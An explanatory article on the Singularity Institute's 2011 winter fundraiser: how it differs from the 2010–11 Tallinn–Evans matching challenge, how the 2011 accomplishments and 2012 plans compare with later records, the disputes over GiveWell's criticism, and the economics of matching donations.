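# The Singularity Institute's December 2011 fundraiser, its summary of the year, and the Tallinn–Evans challenge

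## Two winter fundraisers and who matched the gifts

The Singularity Institute was a small American charity that worked on the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than humans. On 27 December 2011 it opened its 2011 winter fundraiser, which sought $100,000, and published with the appeal a summary of its work that year and its plans for the next. The institute named no matching donor for this drive. The previous winter, from 21 December 2010 to 20 January 2011, it had run the Tallinn–Evans challenge, in which Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans promised to match other people's gifts up to a total of $125,000. People easily mistake the summary of 2011 for part of that earlier appeal.

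### The institute around 2011

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. (It took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in January 2013, and old posts on its website now carry that name.) The founders' stated mission was to build a "Friendly" AI, their term for smarter-than-human AI designed so that its goals are good for humanity. By 2010 the mission on the institute's tax forms had widened to include the theory of safe self-improving AI, support for a research community, and humanity's odds of surviving future technology in general. The last is a concern with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

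Outsiders mostly encountered the Singularity Institute through the Singularity Summit, its annual public conference on future technology, which drew about 1,000 people according to the institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011). The institute's supporters gathered on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality that Yudkowsky started in February 2009. The institute maintained the site and recruited there.

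The institute was a small operation. Holden Karnofsky (2011), of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed some of the staff in February 2011 and noted expenses of about $500,000 a year. Income over the previous year had been $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 and the president, Michael Vassar, about $60,000. These were rough spoken figures, but Brandon Reinhart, who had no tie to the institute, examined its tax filings up to 2009 in *SIAI—An Examination* (2011) and similarly found that a few large donors supplied most of the revenue and that the reserves would not have covered a year of operation. The institute had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009. The $100,000 drive was worth about a fifth of a year's spending.

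Luke Muehlhauser, who had arrived as an intern in April 2011, became Executive Director in November, some weeks before the winter fundraiser opened. He soon began publishing monthly progress reports, and most of what is known about the fundraiser's timetable comes from them.

### Tallinn, Evans and the match of 2010

Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, was a founder of Skype and the investment firm Ambient Sound Investments. Evans was chief executive of Quinly, a startup that made mobile applications. According to MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, the two men would match every dollar that anyone else gave by 20 January 2011, up to a total of $125,000.

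The institute described Evans as a long-time donor and Tallinn as a more recent one. Evans left little on record about his motives. A commenter on the appeal that the Singularity Institute (2012) posted to LessWrong two years later listed Evans among the supporters who had come through writing on the singularity (the prospect of machines that rapidly outgrow human intelligence) rather than through an interest in rationality.

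In the endorsement that the institute printed with the challenge, Tallinn wrote that human beings would this century give up their place as the most intelligent species, and that they would have one chance to get the change right. He had found no organisation on his side of the planet that took the matter as seriously, so he would follow this one "across 10 time zones". A few weeks after the challenge closed, the institute's staff told Karnofsky, an evaluator whose good opinion they wanted, that Tallinn had spent several days going round the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas and had found none.

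A better source is *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, an exchange that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) jointly edited that May. Tallinn put the chance of humanity dying in a disaster involving artificial general intelligence (a machine with abilities as broad as a person's) at a double-digit percentage. He compared the situation to having a terminal disease, where the patient looks for a cure without asking what else it might be good for. Karnofsky doubted that anyone could do useful work so early, and compared it to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use. Tallinn granted that the moment might not be ideal but thought that doing nothing was much worse.

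Tallinn was more measured about the institute itself than the endorsement suggests. He said that he knew little of its research output and that its main contribution, by far, was to have pointed out the problem. It was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. As a programmer, he vouched for the intelligence of the staff. He wanted them to build safety tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut down an AI if its behaviour strayed from what its makers expected. He thought they had enough money for what they were then doing, but wanted them to think about how more money could speed up the search for answers. Tallinn seems to have given because he thought the problem was enormous and almost nobody else was working on it, and much less because of the institute's results so far.

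Other donors had given the full $125,000 by the closing date. According to MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!*, the match brought the total to $250,000 for the institute's operations in 2011. That was about half a year's expenses.

### The drive of December 2011

The next winter's appeal did not mention a matching donor or any doubling of gifts. MIRI's *2011 Machine Intelligence Research Institute Winter Fundraiser* (2011) asked for $100,000 by 20 January 2012 to pay for a redesigned website, new research papers and a bigger Summit in San Francisco. Louie Helm (2011), the institute's Director of Development, posted a copy of the fundraiser page's text to LessWrong as *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*. That copy kept the institute's old name and did not mention a match either. When the institute did have a match to offer, in the winter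 before and in three other drives of the period, it said so in the first sentence. A private arrangement with a large donor is conceivable, but an unannounced match could not have encouraged other people to give.

Nobody seems to have traced how Tallinn's name became attached to the wrong winter, but a quotation in the 2011 appeal may explain it. Helm's copy of the appeal closes with a few lines from Tallinn, whom it introduces as a co-founder of Skype. They are a shortened version of his 2010 endorsement, without the sentences about machines steering history and the ten time zones. A reader who knew that Tallinn had once matched gifts to the institute in midwinter could easily conclude from these lines that this was the drive he had matched. The dates would have added to the confusion, because both drives opened in the last days of December with a deadline of 20 January.

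The money came in slowly. Helm's headline figure of 20% means about $20,000 had been raised by the last days of December. One commenter, a fairly regular donor, had not heard of the drive until Helm's post and found nothing about it in their email. On 16 January, four days before the deadline, Muehlhauser reported in MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012) that the drive had raised more than $40,000. On 5 February, MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, January 2012* (2012) reported that the institute was still about $30,000 short and gave 20 February as the new deadline. MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, February 2012* (2012) reported that the drive had finished with "much more than our target".

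MIRI's *2011-2012 Winter Fundraiser Completed* (2012) reports that 101 donors gave $143,048.84 over 56 days, an average of about $1,400 each. If the 5 February figure was up to date, about $73,000 of this, half the total, arrived in the last fifteen days. A few large gifts could explain the late increase, but the institute gave no breakdown.

### Five drives in two years

The institute usually raised money through matching challenges, but its December 2011 drive had no matching. In July 2011, nineteen backers, including Evans, offered to match up to $125,000 in donations (MIRI, *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge*, 2011). Donors reached that limit near midnight on 29 August, two days early (MIRI, *2011 Summer Matching Challenge Success!*, 2011).

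MIRI (2012) lists four backers for the July 2012 drive: Tallinn again, Alexei Andreev, Tomer Kagan (a board member who ran the startup Quixey) and Brandon Reinhart, who had gone through the tax filings a year before. They offered $150,000 in matching funds, and donors reached the limit on 29 July, according to MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012). In December 2012 Evans and seven others put up $115,000. MIRI first set the deadline at 5 January 2013 and later moved it to 20 January. Donors had met this goal too by then, according to MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge a Success!* (2013).

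| Drive | Goal for donors' gifts | Matching donors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn–Evans challenge, 21 December 2010 to 20 January 2011 | $125,000 | Jaan Tallinn, Edwin Evans | Goal met; $250,000 with the match |
| Summer 2011, to 31 August | $125,000 | Edwin Evans and 18 other backers | Goal met on 29 August; $250,000 with the match |
| 2011 winter fundraiser, 27 December 2011 to 20 February 2012 | $100,000 | None named | $143,048.84 from 101 donors |
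| Summer 2012, to 31 July | $150,000 | Jaan Tallinn, Tomer Kagan, Alexei Andreev, Brandon Reinhart | Goal met on 29 July; $300,000 with the match |
| Winter 2012–13, 6 December 2012 to 20 January 2013 | $115,000 | Edwin Evans, Mihaly Barasz, Rob Zahra, Alexei Andreev, Jeff Bone, Michael Blume, Guy Srinivasan, Kevin Fischer | Goal met; $230,000 with the match |

The totals in the last column are not directly comparable because some include matching money, which made up half of the $250,000 raised a year earlier. Without matching money, the 2011 winter fundraiser's $143,048.84 was more than the $125,000 credited to ordinary donors in each of the two drives before it, and more than the $115,000 of the winter after. This does not show that a match made no difference. The institute reported the matched drives only up to their limits, so the table omits any gifts beyond those limits, and some of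 the usual backers may have been among the 101 donors. The 2011 winter fundraiser also had an extra month to raise money.

### What a match adds

The institute had used matching gifts since at least the winter of 2005–06, when Thiel matched $100,000. If the public gives x dollars and the backers have set a limit of C, the backers give the smaller of x and C. Once the public has given C, the charity has received 2C in total, and the backers match no further gifts.

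How much more the charity has because of a donor's gift depends on what the backers would have done with any unclaimed money. If they would have kept it or given it to something unrelated, each dollar given below the limit brings the charity two. If they would have given it to the same charity anyway, each dollar brings one, and the match only announces a gift already decided on. If they would have passed on a share p of the unclaimed money regardless, each dollar brings 2 − p dollars, so at a share of 80% a dollar adds $1.20.

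Even when a match is sincere, a donor brings in no extra matching money if others would have reached the limit anyway. Donors reached the limit two days early in both summers, so many of those who gave towards the end probably added only their own money.

A match can also encourage the backer to give more, because he or she expects to double other people's gifts. The charity then gains even if the small donors have misunderstood the offer. American tax law gives charities another reason to seek small gifts. To remain a public charity, an organisation has to draw a certain share of its support from the broad public, and only a limited part of any one large donor's money counts towards that share. This could have mattered to the institute, which relied heavily on a few people, though it did not give this reason in any of the four announcements.

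Jeff Kaufman criticizes the usual charity match in *What should "counterfactual donation" mean?* (2017), writing that a donor's gift generally does not affect how much of the matching money the charity receives. The institute's matches may have worked this way too. It used the phrase "double your impact" in its appeals to donors for three of the four matched drives, but did not explain in any of them what would happen to unclaimed matching money. Evans backed three of the four matches, and six of the eight backers of the December 2012 match, including Evans, had also backed the one in summer 2011. People who give that regularly would probably have given something without a match, though it is unclear how much. Neither Tallinn nor Evans seems to have said what he would have done if the public had fallen short in January 2011.

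One backer, who had put $1,100 into the summer 2011 match, did describe a plan, which they said was non-binding, to give only the share of that money that the public claimed and spend the rest on a party. This backer intended a real match, but the $1,100 was only about 1% of the $125,000 on offer.

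## What the summary claimed for 2011 and what donors asked of it

The institute had no matching donations to offer in December 2011, so it had to win donors over mainly with its record. In the summary, according to Louie Helm's copy of the appeal, the institute called 2011 its biggest year yet and listed eight accomplishments. Three were events, three were finished work, and the other two, a website redesign and an outline of open research problems, had only begun. Most of the list had already appeared in some form in the institute's July 2011 appeal.

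| Accomplishment in the summary | State in December 2011 | In the July 2011 appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity Summit in New York, more than 900 attending | Event | A plan |
| Smaller Summit in Salt Lake City | Event | An accomplishment |
| One-week Rationality Minicamp, ten-week Rationality Boot Camp | Events | Minicamp an accomplishment; Boot Camp absent |
| Research Associates programme, seven researchers | Finished | An accomplishment, with no number |
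| Singularity FAQ, IntelligenceExplosion.com, Friendly-AI.com | Finished | FAQ an accomplishment; the other two absent |
| Three chapters for Springer's *The Singularity Hypothesis*, four other papers | Finished, chapters not yet in print | A plan |
| New website design | Begun | A plan |
| Outline of open problems | Begun | A plan |

MIRI's July appeal looked back over eighteen months and the December summary covered the calendar year, so some overlap was natural. Still, anyone who had read the appeal would have found less news in the December list than its length suggests. The main additions were the New York Summit, the Boot Camp, two websites and the chapters.

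### The eight items against other records

The New York Summit went ahead as the institute had planned in July. The attendance figure is the institute's own and is consistent with the 1,000 or so that the *Strategic Plan* gave for the conference. The summary names eight speakers, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, the economist Tyler Cowen, the physicist Max Tegmark and Peter Thiel. Thiel was a major donor and Tegmark had joined the advisory board, but speaking at the Summit is weak evidence that someone shared the institute's views. Karnofsky had told the staff in February 2011 that many impressive people spoke at Summits but few explicitly endorsed the mission or the institute's ability to carry it out.

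The Minicamp and Boot Camp were courses in clear reasoning, work that the institute spun off in 2012 as the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). The Boot Camp's length matches an earlier comment that Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's visiting fellows programme, added to Karnofsky's notes. He wrote that the fellows programme would end in March and a "Rationality Bootcamp" would run from the first week of June to mid-August, about ten weeks. The fellows programme had cost about $15,000 a month, so its replacement may well have been one of the year's larger expenses. The institute had called the Minicamp "wildly successful" in July, but neither appeal gives the number of participants or mentions what they did afterwards.

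The seven Research Associates were outside researchers who coordinated their work with the institute. The summary does not name them, but one was probably Daniel Dewey. *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser, 2012) describes him as an associate recently hired by the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that also worked on existential risk. His hiring is a small sign that the programme attracted capable people.

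The Singularity FAQ, later renamed the "Intelligence Explosion FAQ" in MIRI's own copy of the summary, answered common questions about the institute's ideas. Muehlhauser counted it among the documents he had written to clarify the institute's case, but conceded in the same reply that its arguments were often vague.

In July the institute had planned to *publish* three chapters in the Springer volume, and in December it reported that it had *written* them. Springer brought the book out as *Singularity Hypotheses*, with a copyright date of 2012. The summary gives no titles for the chapters or for the four other papers. Two of the chapters were almost certainly "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, and an essay by Muehlhauser and Helm that Muehlhauser cited as "The Singularity and Machine Ethics". Yudkowsky's "Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize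 Valuable Futures", which dates from 2011, is a likely candidate for the other papers. Another may be a paper that Peter de Blanc, a research fellow, had submitted by early 2011 to a conference on artificial general intelligence. In its July appeal the institute counted seven research papers since the start of 2010, which may include some of the four.

The summary lists the new website and the open-problems document among both the accomplishments, because work on them had begun, and the plans, because it had not finished. The institute expected the site in the first quarter of 2012. The open-problems document moved slowly, and in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky still had "a bunch of open problems" to describe.

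The summary lists eight things the institute did but not what came of them. The closest it comes to a result is attendance at the Summit. The July appeal had done a little better, crediting the institute with helping the philosopher David Chalmers write a paper on the singularity that drew enough responses to fill an issue of an academic journal. No charity could have shown in 2011 that it had lowered the risk of a catastrophe decades away, but the institute could have reported how many people the camps had trained, or which donors and researchers had first come to it through a Summit. It had at least some of this information, because Muehlhauser's 2012 reply named Chalmers and Tomer Kagan, the donor and board member, as people the Summit had brought in.

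### The quarrel over the GiveWell interview

Commenters on Helm's post were more interested in what the institute would do with new money. One advised donors to read GiveWell's interview from earlier that year and thought it was a bad sign that the institute had "no immediate plans" for additional funding.

The interview notes mostly support this. Karnofsky asked whether substantially more funding would lead to more activity, and was told that the institute had no immediate plans for more funding. The staff then mentioned some possible uses. Michael Vassar, the president, wanted to start a Persistent Problems Group, in which recognised experts would sort through the research on confusing popular subjects such as nutrition, though the group might not be part of the institute. The staff were also thinking about better living and working quarters, and liked to keep a small surplus in case they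 met someone worth hiring. A project to build a Friendly AI could one day cost several million dollars a year, but the institute did not yet have the groundwork or the team for it. Karnofsky concluded that the institute was not yet asking GiveWell to recommend it to new donors.

Readers had already argued about this answer when the notes came out. In the comments on *GiveWell.org interviews SIAI* (2011), one was disappointed that the institute had no definite plan for using more money. Another replied that the institute needed cash to hire the right people when they came along, and could not expand the way a health programme in a poor country can. A third had given almost nothing, partly because they had no idea what a donation would do.

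In December, Muehlhauser replied that the interview was old and that Murray's answers had not represented the institute well. Since then the institute had published its *Strategic Plan*, Muehlhauser had given a video interview about its use of funds, and the appeal itself listed plans. Helm objected much more strongly, writing that Karnofsky had picked Murray himself, that Murray knew nothing about the institute's funding needs, and that it was "a complete lie" to call the result an interview with the institute. He compared it to questioning a random boy scout about the finances of the Boy Scouts of America. He also guessed that no leader or board member had seen the notes before publication.

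Karnofsky then explained that he had emailed Vassar to ask whom he should meet, and that Vassar had arranged for him to see Murray. Karnofsky had already spoken with Vassar about the institute, as he mentioned in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). Justin Shovelain and a donor to the institute also attended the meeting. Karnofsky sent the notes to Murray, who asked him to check them with Vassar and Amy Willey, the chief operating officer. Both sent corrections, which Karnofsky incorporated. He offered to hold another conversation about funding and publish new notes.

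The document supports him. Its opening note credits Murray and Willey with comments and corrections, and a marginal comment quotes an email in which Willey gave the institute's gross receipts for 2009 as $631,794. Helm, who had joined the staff in September 2011, seven months after the interview, thanked Karnofsky and admitted that he had not known these details. Muehlhauser's milder complaint is more convincing. By December the institute had a new director and a published strategy, and the Persistent Problems Group was not among its plans. An answer from February was a poor guide to what the institute would do with money in 2012, even if it was authorised at the time.

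Helm also complained that GiveWell's methods would keep it from recognizing a charity as good as the institute. Karnofsky had argued in two earlier posts that donors should weigh any estimate of a charity's impact against a prior, an expectation based on what they already know about such things. He argued that a less reliable estimate should change their minds less. Helm thought this amounted to marking down any charity that looked too effective to be believed. Karnofsky replied that he was only asking for extraordinary evidence for extraordinary claims, and that he had told the institute how it could supply some.

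Carl Shulman, who worked on research for the institute, accepted Karnofsky's general method but not the distributions he had used as examples. If the value of charities follows a normal distribution, a bell curve with very thin tails, then results far above the average are so improbable that hardly any evidence could establish them. Shulman pointed out that such results have happened, as with the eradication of smallpox. His objection to the examples seems right, but it gives donors no particular reason to expect a comparable result from the institute.

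Another commenter raised a more practical problem with the first plan on the list, which was to hold the next Summit. The Summit usually broke even or made a little money, so "my marginal dollar will not make or break the Summit". The staff had told Karnofsky the same thing about the Summit's finances in February. A marginal dollar is one given on top of what the charity would have anyway, and its value depends on what the charity does only because it receives that dollar. Extra money might have enlarged the Summit, since the appeal promised a "bigger and better" one, but the appeal gave no price for any of the six plans. Muehlhauser had pointed donors to this list to learn what new money would do, but they could not really tell from it.

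The commenter thought the list undersold the institute and, meaning to help, drafted a replacement for the page. They believed the page should explain what the researchers were working on and why those were the right problems.

### Reinhart's reading of the tax filings

One participant in the thread suggested that donors read an "examination" of the institute instead of the interview. This was evidently Reinhart's *SIAI—An Examination*, the study of the tax filings. Reinhart had never given to the institute, but had pledged to pay for one person to attend the Minicamp and wanted to know whether to give more.

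He expected to find that the institute and its Summit lost money and that the institute had a wide base of small donors, but he was wrong about all three. In the filings from 2002 to 2009, the institute took in more than it spent in every year except 2008, when it seemed to be spending the previous year's surplus. The Summit began to produce a surplus in 2010. Three donors gave most of the public support in 2007: Thiel ($125,000), Robert Zahra ($123,000) and Brian Cartmell ($75,000). The officers' pay jumped in 2006, then fell steadily while the institute added programmes. Yudkowsky explained that his listed pay for 2009, $95,000, included a month of his 2010 salary that the payroll company had put in the wrong year.

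Reinhart judged the institute's use of funds "highly efficient" and decided to donate more than he had pledged. The tax filings are good evidence that the institute was solvent and lived within its means. They are much weaker evidence of efficiency, which depends on what the spending achieved, because they contain almost nothing about the quality of research. Reinhart recognised this. He wanted the institute to tell supporters more about what its researchers were doing, and asked how donors would be able to verify the value of that work in the coming years. He also asked which projects it would start at once if it had more money. Karnofsky had asked a similar question in February, and the December summary did not settle it.

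### Karnofsky's criticism of May 2012

GiveWell had previously confined itself to areas such as international aid, but by May 2012 it was willing to consider any sort of charity. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell still did not plan to recommend the institute. He thought withholding money would probably do more for the institute's own mission than giving it, though he was less sure that the institute should have no funding at all.

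Much of the post is about the theory of Friendly AI, but its section on the organisation, which a reader reposted for separate discussion as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*, is directly relevant to the 2011 list. Karnofsky found the institute's achievements too slight for a group that hoped to solve the problem of safe AI before anyone else built an AI, and that claimed its people had unusual insight into rationality. He wanted evidence that outsiders could recognise, such as successful products, major prizes or clear innovations. He welcomed the *Strategic Plan* and the monthly reports, but saw no clear measures by which the institute was agreeing to be judged, apart from basic goals such as designing a new website and vague ones such as publishing more papers. Both goals were among the stated purposes of the 2011 winter fundraiser.

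He was also unimpressed by the endorsements. Supporters had cited Thiel and Kurzweil to him, but after watching both speak at Summits, he suspected they disagreed with the institute about AI. The staff seemed to him to spend most of their time on LessWrong posts, rationality training and popular books, and to produce few publications per person. The summary partly supports this, since five of its eight items are conferences, courses or websites. He also thought the 2009 theft, which equaled about 22% of that year's $541,080 budget, showed a serious failure of hiring or financial controls.

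Muehlhauser had seen a draft and told Karnofsky that he generally agreed with the complaints about "past organizational competence". In his full reply that July he conceded several of them. He wrote that the institute lacked impressive endorsements and, as far as he knew, had not tried very hard to get any. He also wrote that its leaders had often been "pretty irrational" about how to develop an organisation. Two former employees had committed the theft. Earlier in 2012 the institute had won judgments requiring them to repay the full amount, and it had recovered several thousand dollars. At least three staff members and the treasurer now checked the accounts regularly.

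Muehlhauser objected that commercial products would distract the institute from its main work and that success in life was only weak evidence of rationality. He said the institute had deliberately put building a movement ahead of research, because a serious research team would first need a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians who cared about the problem. This is a sensible explanation of the 2011 list, but under that strategy the natural measures of a good year would be new donors and potential researchers, and the summary gives no figures for either.

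The staff partly disagreed about what money had done for the institute. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky attributed the recent improvements partly to better funding. Muehlhauser doubted this, because many of the changes had cost very little and others had cost less than things the institute used to pay for, such as apartments in Berkeley for visiting fellows. When he became director and telephoned the institute's advisers, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice before. Yudkowsky replied that he had never been able to run the organisation and had known it. Donations, he said, had kept it going until it found someone who could, and had let it take the risk of paying Muehlhauser before anyone knew he would become director. This is an argument for the donations made before 2011, but Muehlhauser's account is a better argument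 for giving during the $100,000 winter drive, when a new director had just begun making inexpensive improvements.

Muehlhauser also argued that it would be easier to reform the institute than to start again, since it had already gathered donors, staff and experience around an unusual problem. Karnofsky was not persuaded, and answered that the more broadly the institute defined its mission, the more impressive it needed to be, because donors would have fewer specific results to check. He also thought donors should compare the institute with every charity asking for their money, including the many that had nothing to do with AI.

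## The six plans for 2012 and what became of each

All six plans in the summary had already appeared in the institute's July 2011 appeal. In MIRI's copies of the two texts, the promises about the website, the Research Associates and new sources of funding are worded identically. For the Summit, the institute changed only the city. It broadened the planned document of open problems from those "related to Friendly AI" to those "in Singularity Research". In July it had promised "documents" arguing for existential risk reduction as optimal philanthropy (then the term for giving where each dollar does the most good), and in December it promised one document. The institute moved July's seventh plan, the book chapters and other papers, to the list of accomplishments.

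The Singularity Institute had already expected to carry out three of the six plans without any growth in donations. Its Strategic Plan of August 2011 sorted projects by how much money the institute would have, and listed a growing Summit, a redesigned website and four to eight more Research Associates as manageable if fundraising stayed level. It was reasonable to carry plans over after five months. With another $500,000, the institute would have hired two full-time researchers and run a summer programme for mathematically gifted young people. The $100,000 drive was part of keeping fundraising level, so the gifts still mattered, but they mostly supported existing work.

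| Plan for 2012 | Change from the July 2011 text | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the Summit in San Francisco | New city | Took place on 13–14 October 2012 | Done |
| Simpler website with planning and policy documents | None | Launched around July 2012 | Done late |
| Document of open research problems | "Friendly AI" became "Singularity Research" | Overview in December 2011; promised series did not start in 2012 | Done in part |
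| More Research Associates | None | Four joined in January 2012, others by July | Done |
| Document on existential risk reduction as optimal philanthropy | "Documents" became "a document" | Related blog posts only | No evidence found |
| Wider funding through targeted grants and a credit card | None | Card in use; no sign of grant applications | No evidence found |

Muehlhauser's monthly progress reports are the best evidence for the timing. He began them because supporters kept telling him they had no idea what the institute was doing. Each report lists what the staff worked on that month, and a charity has a reason to make the list long. The reports are more trustworthy about delays, since nobody had a reason to keep listing a finished project as unfinished.

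### The Summit

The institute held the Summit on 13 and 14 October 2012 at the Nob Hill Masonic Auditorium in San Francisco. MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012) gives the dates and place, and the institute confirmed in its December 2012 appeal that the event took place.

The institute started preparing much earlier than in the previous year, when work had effectively begun in May for an October conference. According to MIRI's report for December 2011, it had already chosen a professional team and confirmed ten major speakers, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and Google's director of research, Peter Norvig. The Nobel Prize-winning psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined the programme later.

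It is harder to tell whether the Summit was "bigger and better", as the appeal had promised. The institute gave no attendance figure in its December 2012 appeal. Its programme income rose by less than 5%, from $282,134 in 2011 to $295,086 in 2012, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. Some of the 2012 income may have been fees for CFAR's first retreats, but most of the programme income in both years probably came from the Summit, because it fell to $1,203 in 2013, after the institute had sold the Summit to Singularity University in 2012. Ticket sales therefore probably didn't grow much.

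### The website and the annual report

A designer was already programming the new website in December 2011. It was due in the first quarter of 2012. One reader of Helm's appeal suggested that volunteers could build the site. The institute replied that it was already far along with a professional, but had other web work for volunteers.

The site was still unfinished according to MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, April 2012* (2012) and *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, May 2012* (2012). In its July newsletter, MIRI (2012) announced that it had just launched the site at Singularity.org, about three months late. The staff had cut the top-level pages to six and checked every reference in the research papers by hand. They had also added a transparency page with policy documents and tax forms going back to 2000, so the institute kept its promise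 on openness.

The institute had set itself more demanding goals in the Strategic Plan. By Muehlhauser's count in July 2012, it had met six of its nine goals for financial and organisational transparency, including policies on conflicts of interest and whistleblowing. It had dropped the goal of five independent board members because Muehlhauser thought small boards worked better. That may be true, but independent directors are also a check on the staff, and the 2009 theft had shown the need for one. The institute put off audited accounts until a professional bookkeeper had tidied up the records. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists only an independent accountant's review, a lighter check than an audit, for the 2012 to 2015 accounts, and the audits begin with 2016.

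The institute seems never to have published its first annual report. Muehlhauser and Michael Anissimov, the media director, began it in December 2011, and Anissimov was still working on it in May 2012. The institute did not mention it among the year's accomplishments in December 2012, and the transparency page has none for 2011. The institute had not promised a report in the summary, so its absence doesn't count against the website plan, but it would have been the obvious place for the results that the summary lacked.

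### The open problems

In December 2011 a reader of Anissimov's *A Brief Summary of Recent Happenings at the Singularity Institute* (2011) asked what the institute was doing about Friendly AI. Muehlhauser answered that its main effort was working towards this document of open problems, so that people everywhere, not just one small group, could work on them. Yudkowsky had already given a talk called "Open Problems in Friendly AI" at the October Summit, and that December Muehlhauser wrote an overview of the problems for LessWrong, "So You Want to Save the World".

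The institute gave differing accounts of whether the overview fulfilled the promise. In its July 2012 appeal, it told donors that it had "outlined the open research problems related to our work". In a review of the Strategic Plan on LessWrong the same month, Muehlhauser wrote that the institute had done this "to some degree". A series of posts by Yudkowsky, also called "Open Problems in Friendly AI", would do it more fully, starting in late August.

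In late September a reader asked whether the open-problems series was still coming. By December Yudkowsky had published twelve posts of another series, on epistemology, which the Singularity Institute described as a precursor. The institute again listed the open-problems series among its plans for the coming months. It had now promised some version of this work in four consecutive appeals.

The series turned into technical papers in 2013. That June, Yudkowsky released a draft of its second instalment, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, written with Marcello Herreshoff. It is about how an AI could have good grounds to trust a successor that reasons the way it does. The difficulty comes from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true. The paper made progress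 on this problem, but it was written for mathematicians and was not a guide to the field. The closest match to the document promised in 2011 is probably *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, the research agenda that Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein wrote for MIRI in December 2014. By that standard, the institute had kept part of its promise by the end of 2012 and kept the rest two years late.

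### The Research Associates

The institute added four associates in January 2012, before the fundraiser closed, according to MIRI's report for that month. They were Tyrrell McAllister, János Kramár, Mihaly Barasz, who was at Google in Switzerland, and Paul Christiano, who later ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI. Kaj Sotala had joined by April. In July Muehlhauser counted half a dozen new associates since the previous August, which was within the Strategic Plan's range of four to eight. He had also hired nearly a dozen remote researchers.

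The plan called for "skilled" researchers, and some of the recruits soon did substantial work. Sotala had two journal papers on the way in April and was a full-time research fellow by September. Christiano was a main organiser of a summer camp for very able high-school mathematicians. He and Barasz also spent a week with Yudkowsky and Herreshoff on one open problem in Friendly AI, and the participants estimated that their progress would be worth one to three papers if published. The associates had four peer-reviewed publications in 2012, none of them by the four people who joined in January, though a few months is a short time to get a paper through review.

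The associates were unpaid, so this plan was one of the institute's clearest successes and also one of those that needed donors' money least.

### The case for existential risk reduction

The institute had been trying to get this document written since before July 2011. It had proposed a paper on philanthropy and AI risk in its 2010 Singularity Research Challenge, which let donors pay for particular projects and was separate from the Tallinn–Evans challenge. Shulman explained in June 2011 that an outside author had taken the paper on but never delivered it. The institute had then passed it to someone else, who had not finished it either. He thought the institute had been much too optimistic about how easily it could get skilled people to make progress on its proposed papers.

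In 2012 the closest work was again Shulman's. In February he wrote four articles for 80,000 Hours, a group that gives advice on careers that do good, on topics such as salary rankings and the odds of becoming Prime Minister of the United Kingdom. MIRI said in its report for that month that later posts would discuss optimal philanthropy and existential risks. In May he published pieces on how philosophers and economists discount the future, on economic growth and disasters, and on what people could eat after an asteroid impact. These subjects relate to existential risk, but a handful of separate posts is not the "well-researched document" that the institute had promised.

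Muehlhauser's "How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction", a series of posts from May 2012, gave cost estimates for many specific projects, some already under way and others waiting for money. The estimates were useful because the six plans had not included any. But the series was written for people who already wanted to reduce AI risk. Someone choosing between the institute and a malaria charity would first need a reason to think that a dollar does more good against AI risk, which cost estimates alone can't provide.

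Anna Salamon had attempted that argument in a talk at the 2010 Summit. She used a rough calculation to argue that research on the singularity deserved support ahead of many other kinds of research. MIRI featured a video of the talk in its July 2012 newsletter, but the talk was two years old by then and was not a document. Nick Bostrom made a full academic case in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), but he did so at the Future of Humanity Institute.

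The institute had dropped the plan from its list by July 2012 and did not restore it that December. The staff may have decided that they no longer needed the document. In its report for December 2011, the institute wrote that the optimal philanthropy movement already had "great awareness" of the case, partly because of work by Shulman and Salamon. Muehlhauser later wrote that Shulman had spent dozens of hours building relationships with the movement. Talking to people directly may well have persuaded more of them than a paper would have, but it left outsiders without a written argument to check.

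### Grants, the credit card and the tax returns

The institute planned to diversify its funding by applying for targeted grants and advertising a credit card that gave it a share of what supporters spent. According to a commenter on Louie Helm's appeal, the institute received $50 for each new account and about 1% of purchases. In December 2012, a donor mentioned having given $500 with the card. The institute did not report how much the card raised, and it is unclear whether it did anything new to advertise it.

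There is no sign that the institute applied for a grant. Muehlhauser wrote in July 2012 that grants had always been a longer-range goal and that the institute needed to be "fixed up" in certain ways before applying would be worthwhile. This is hard to square with the summary, which had listed grant applications among the plans for "the coming year" only seven months before. The institute was advertising for a grants manager that July, so it had not given up on the idea. (The $20,000 grant in MIRI's report for February went the other way: the institute paid it to the philosopher Rachael Briggs for a paper on Yudkowsky's decision theory.)

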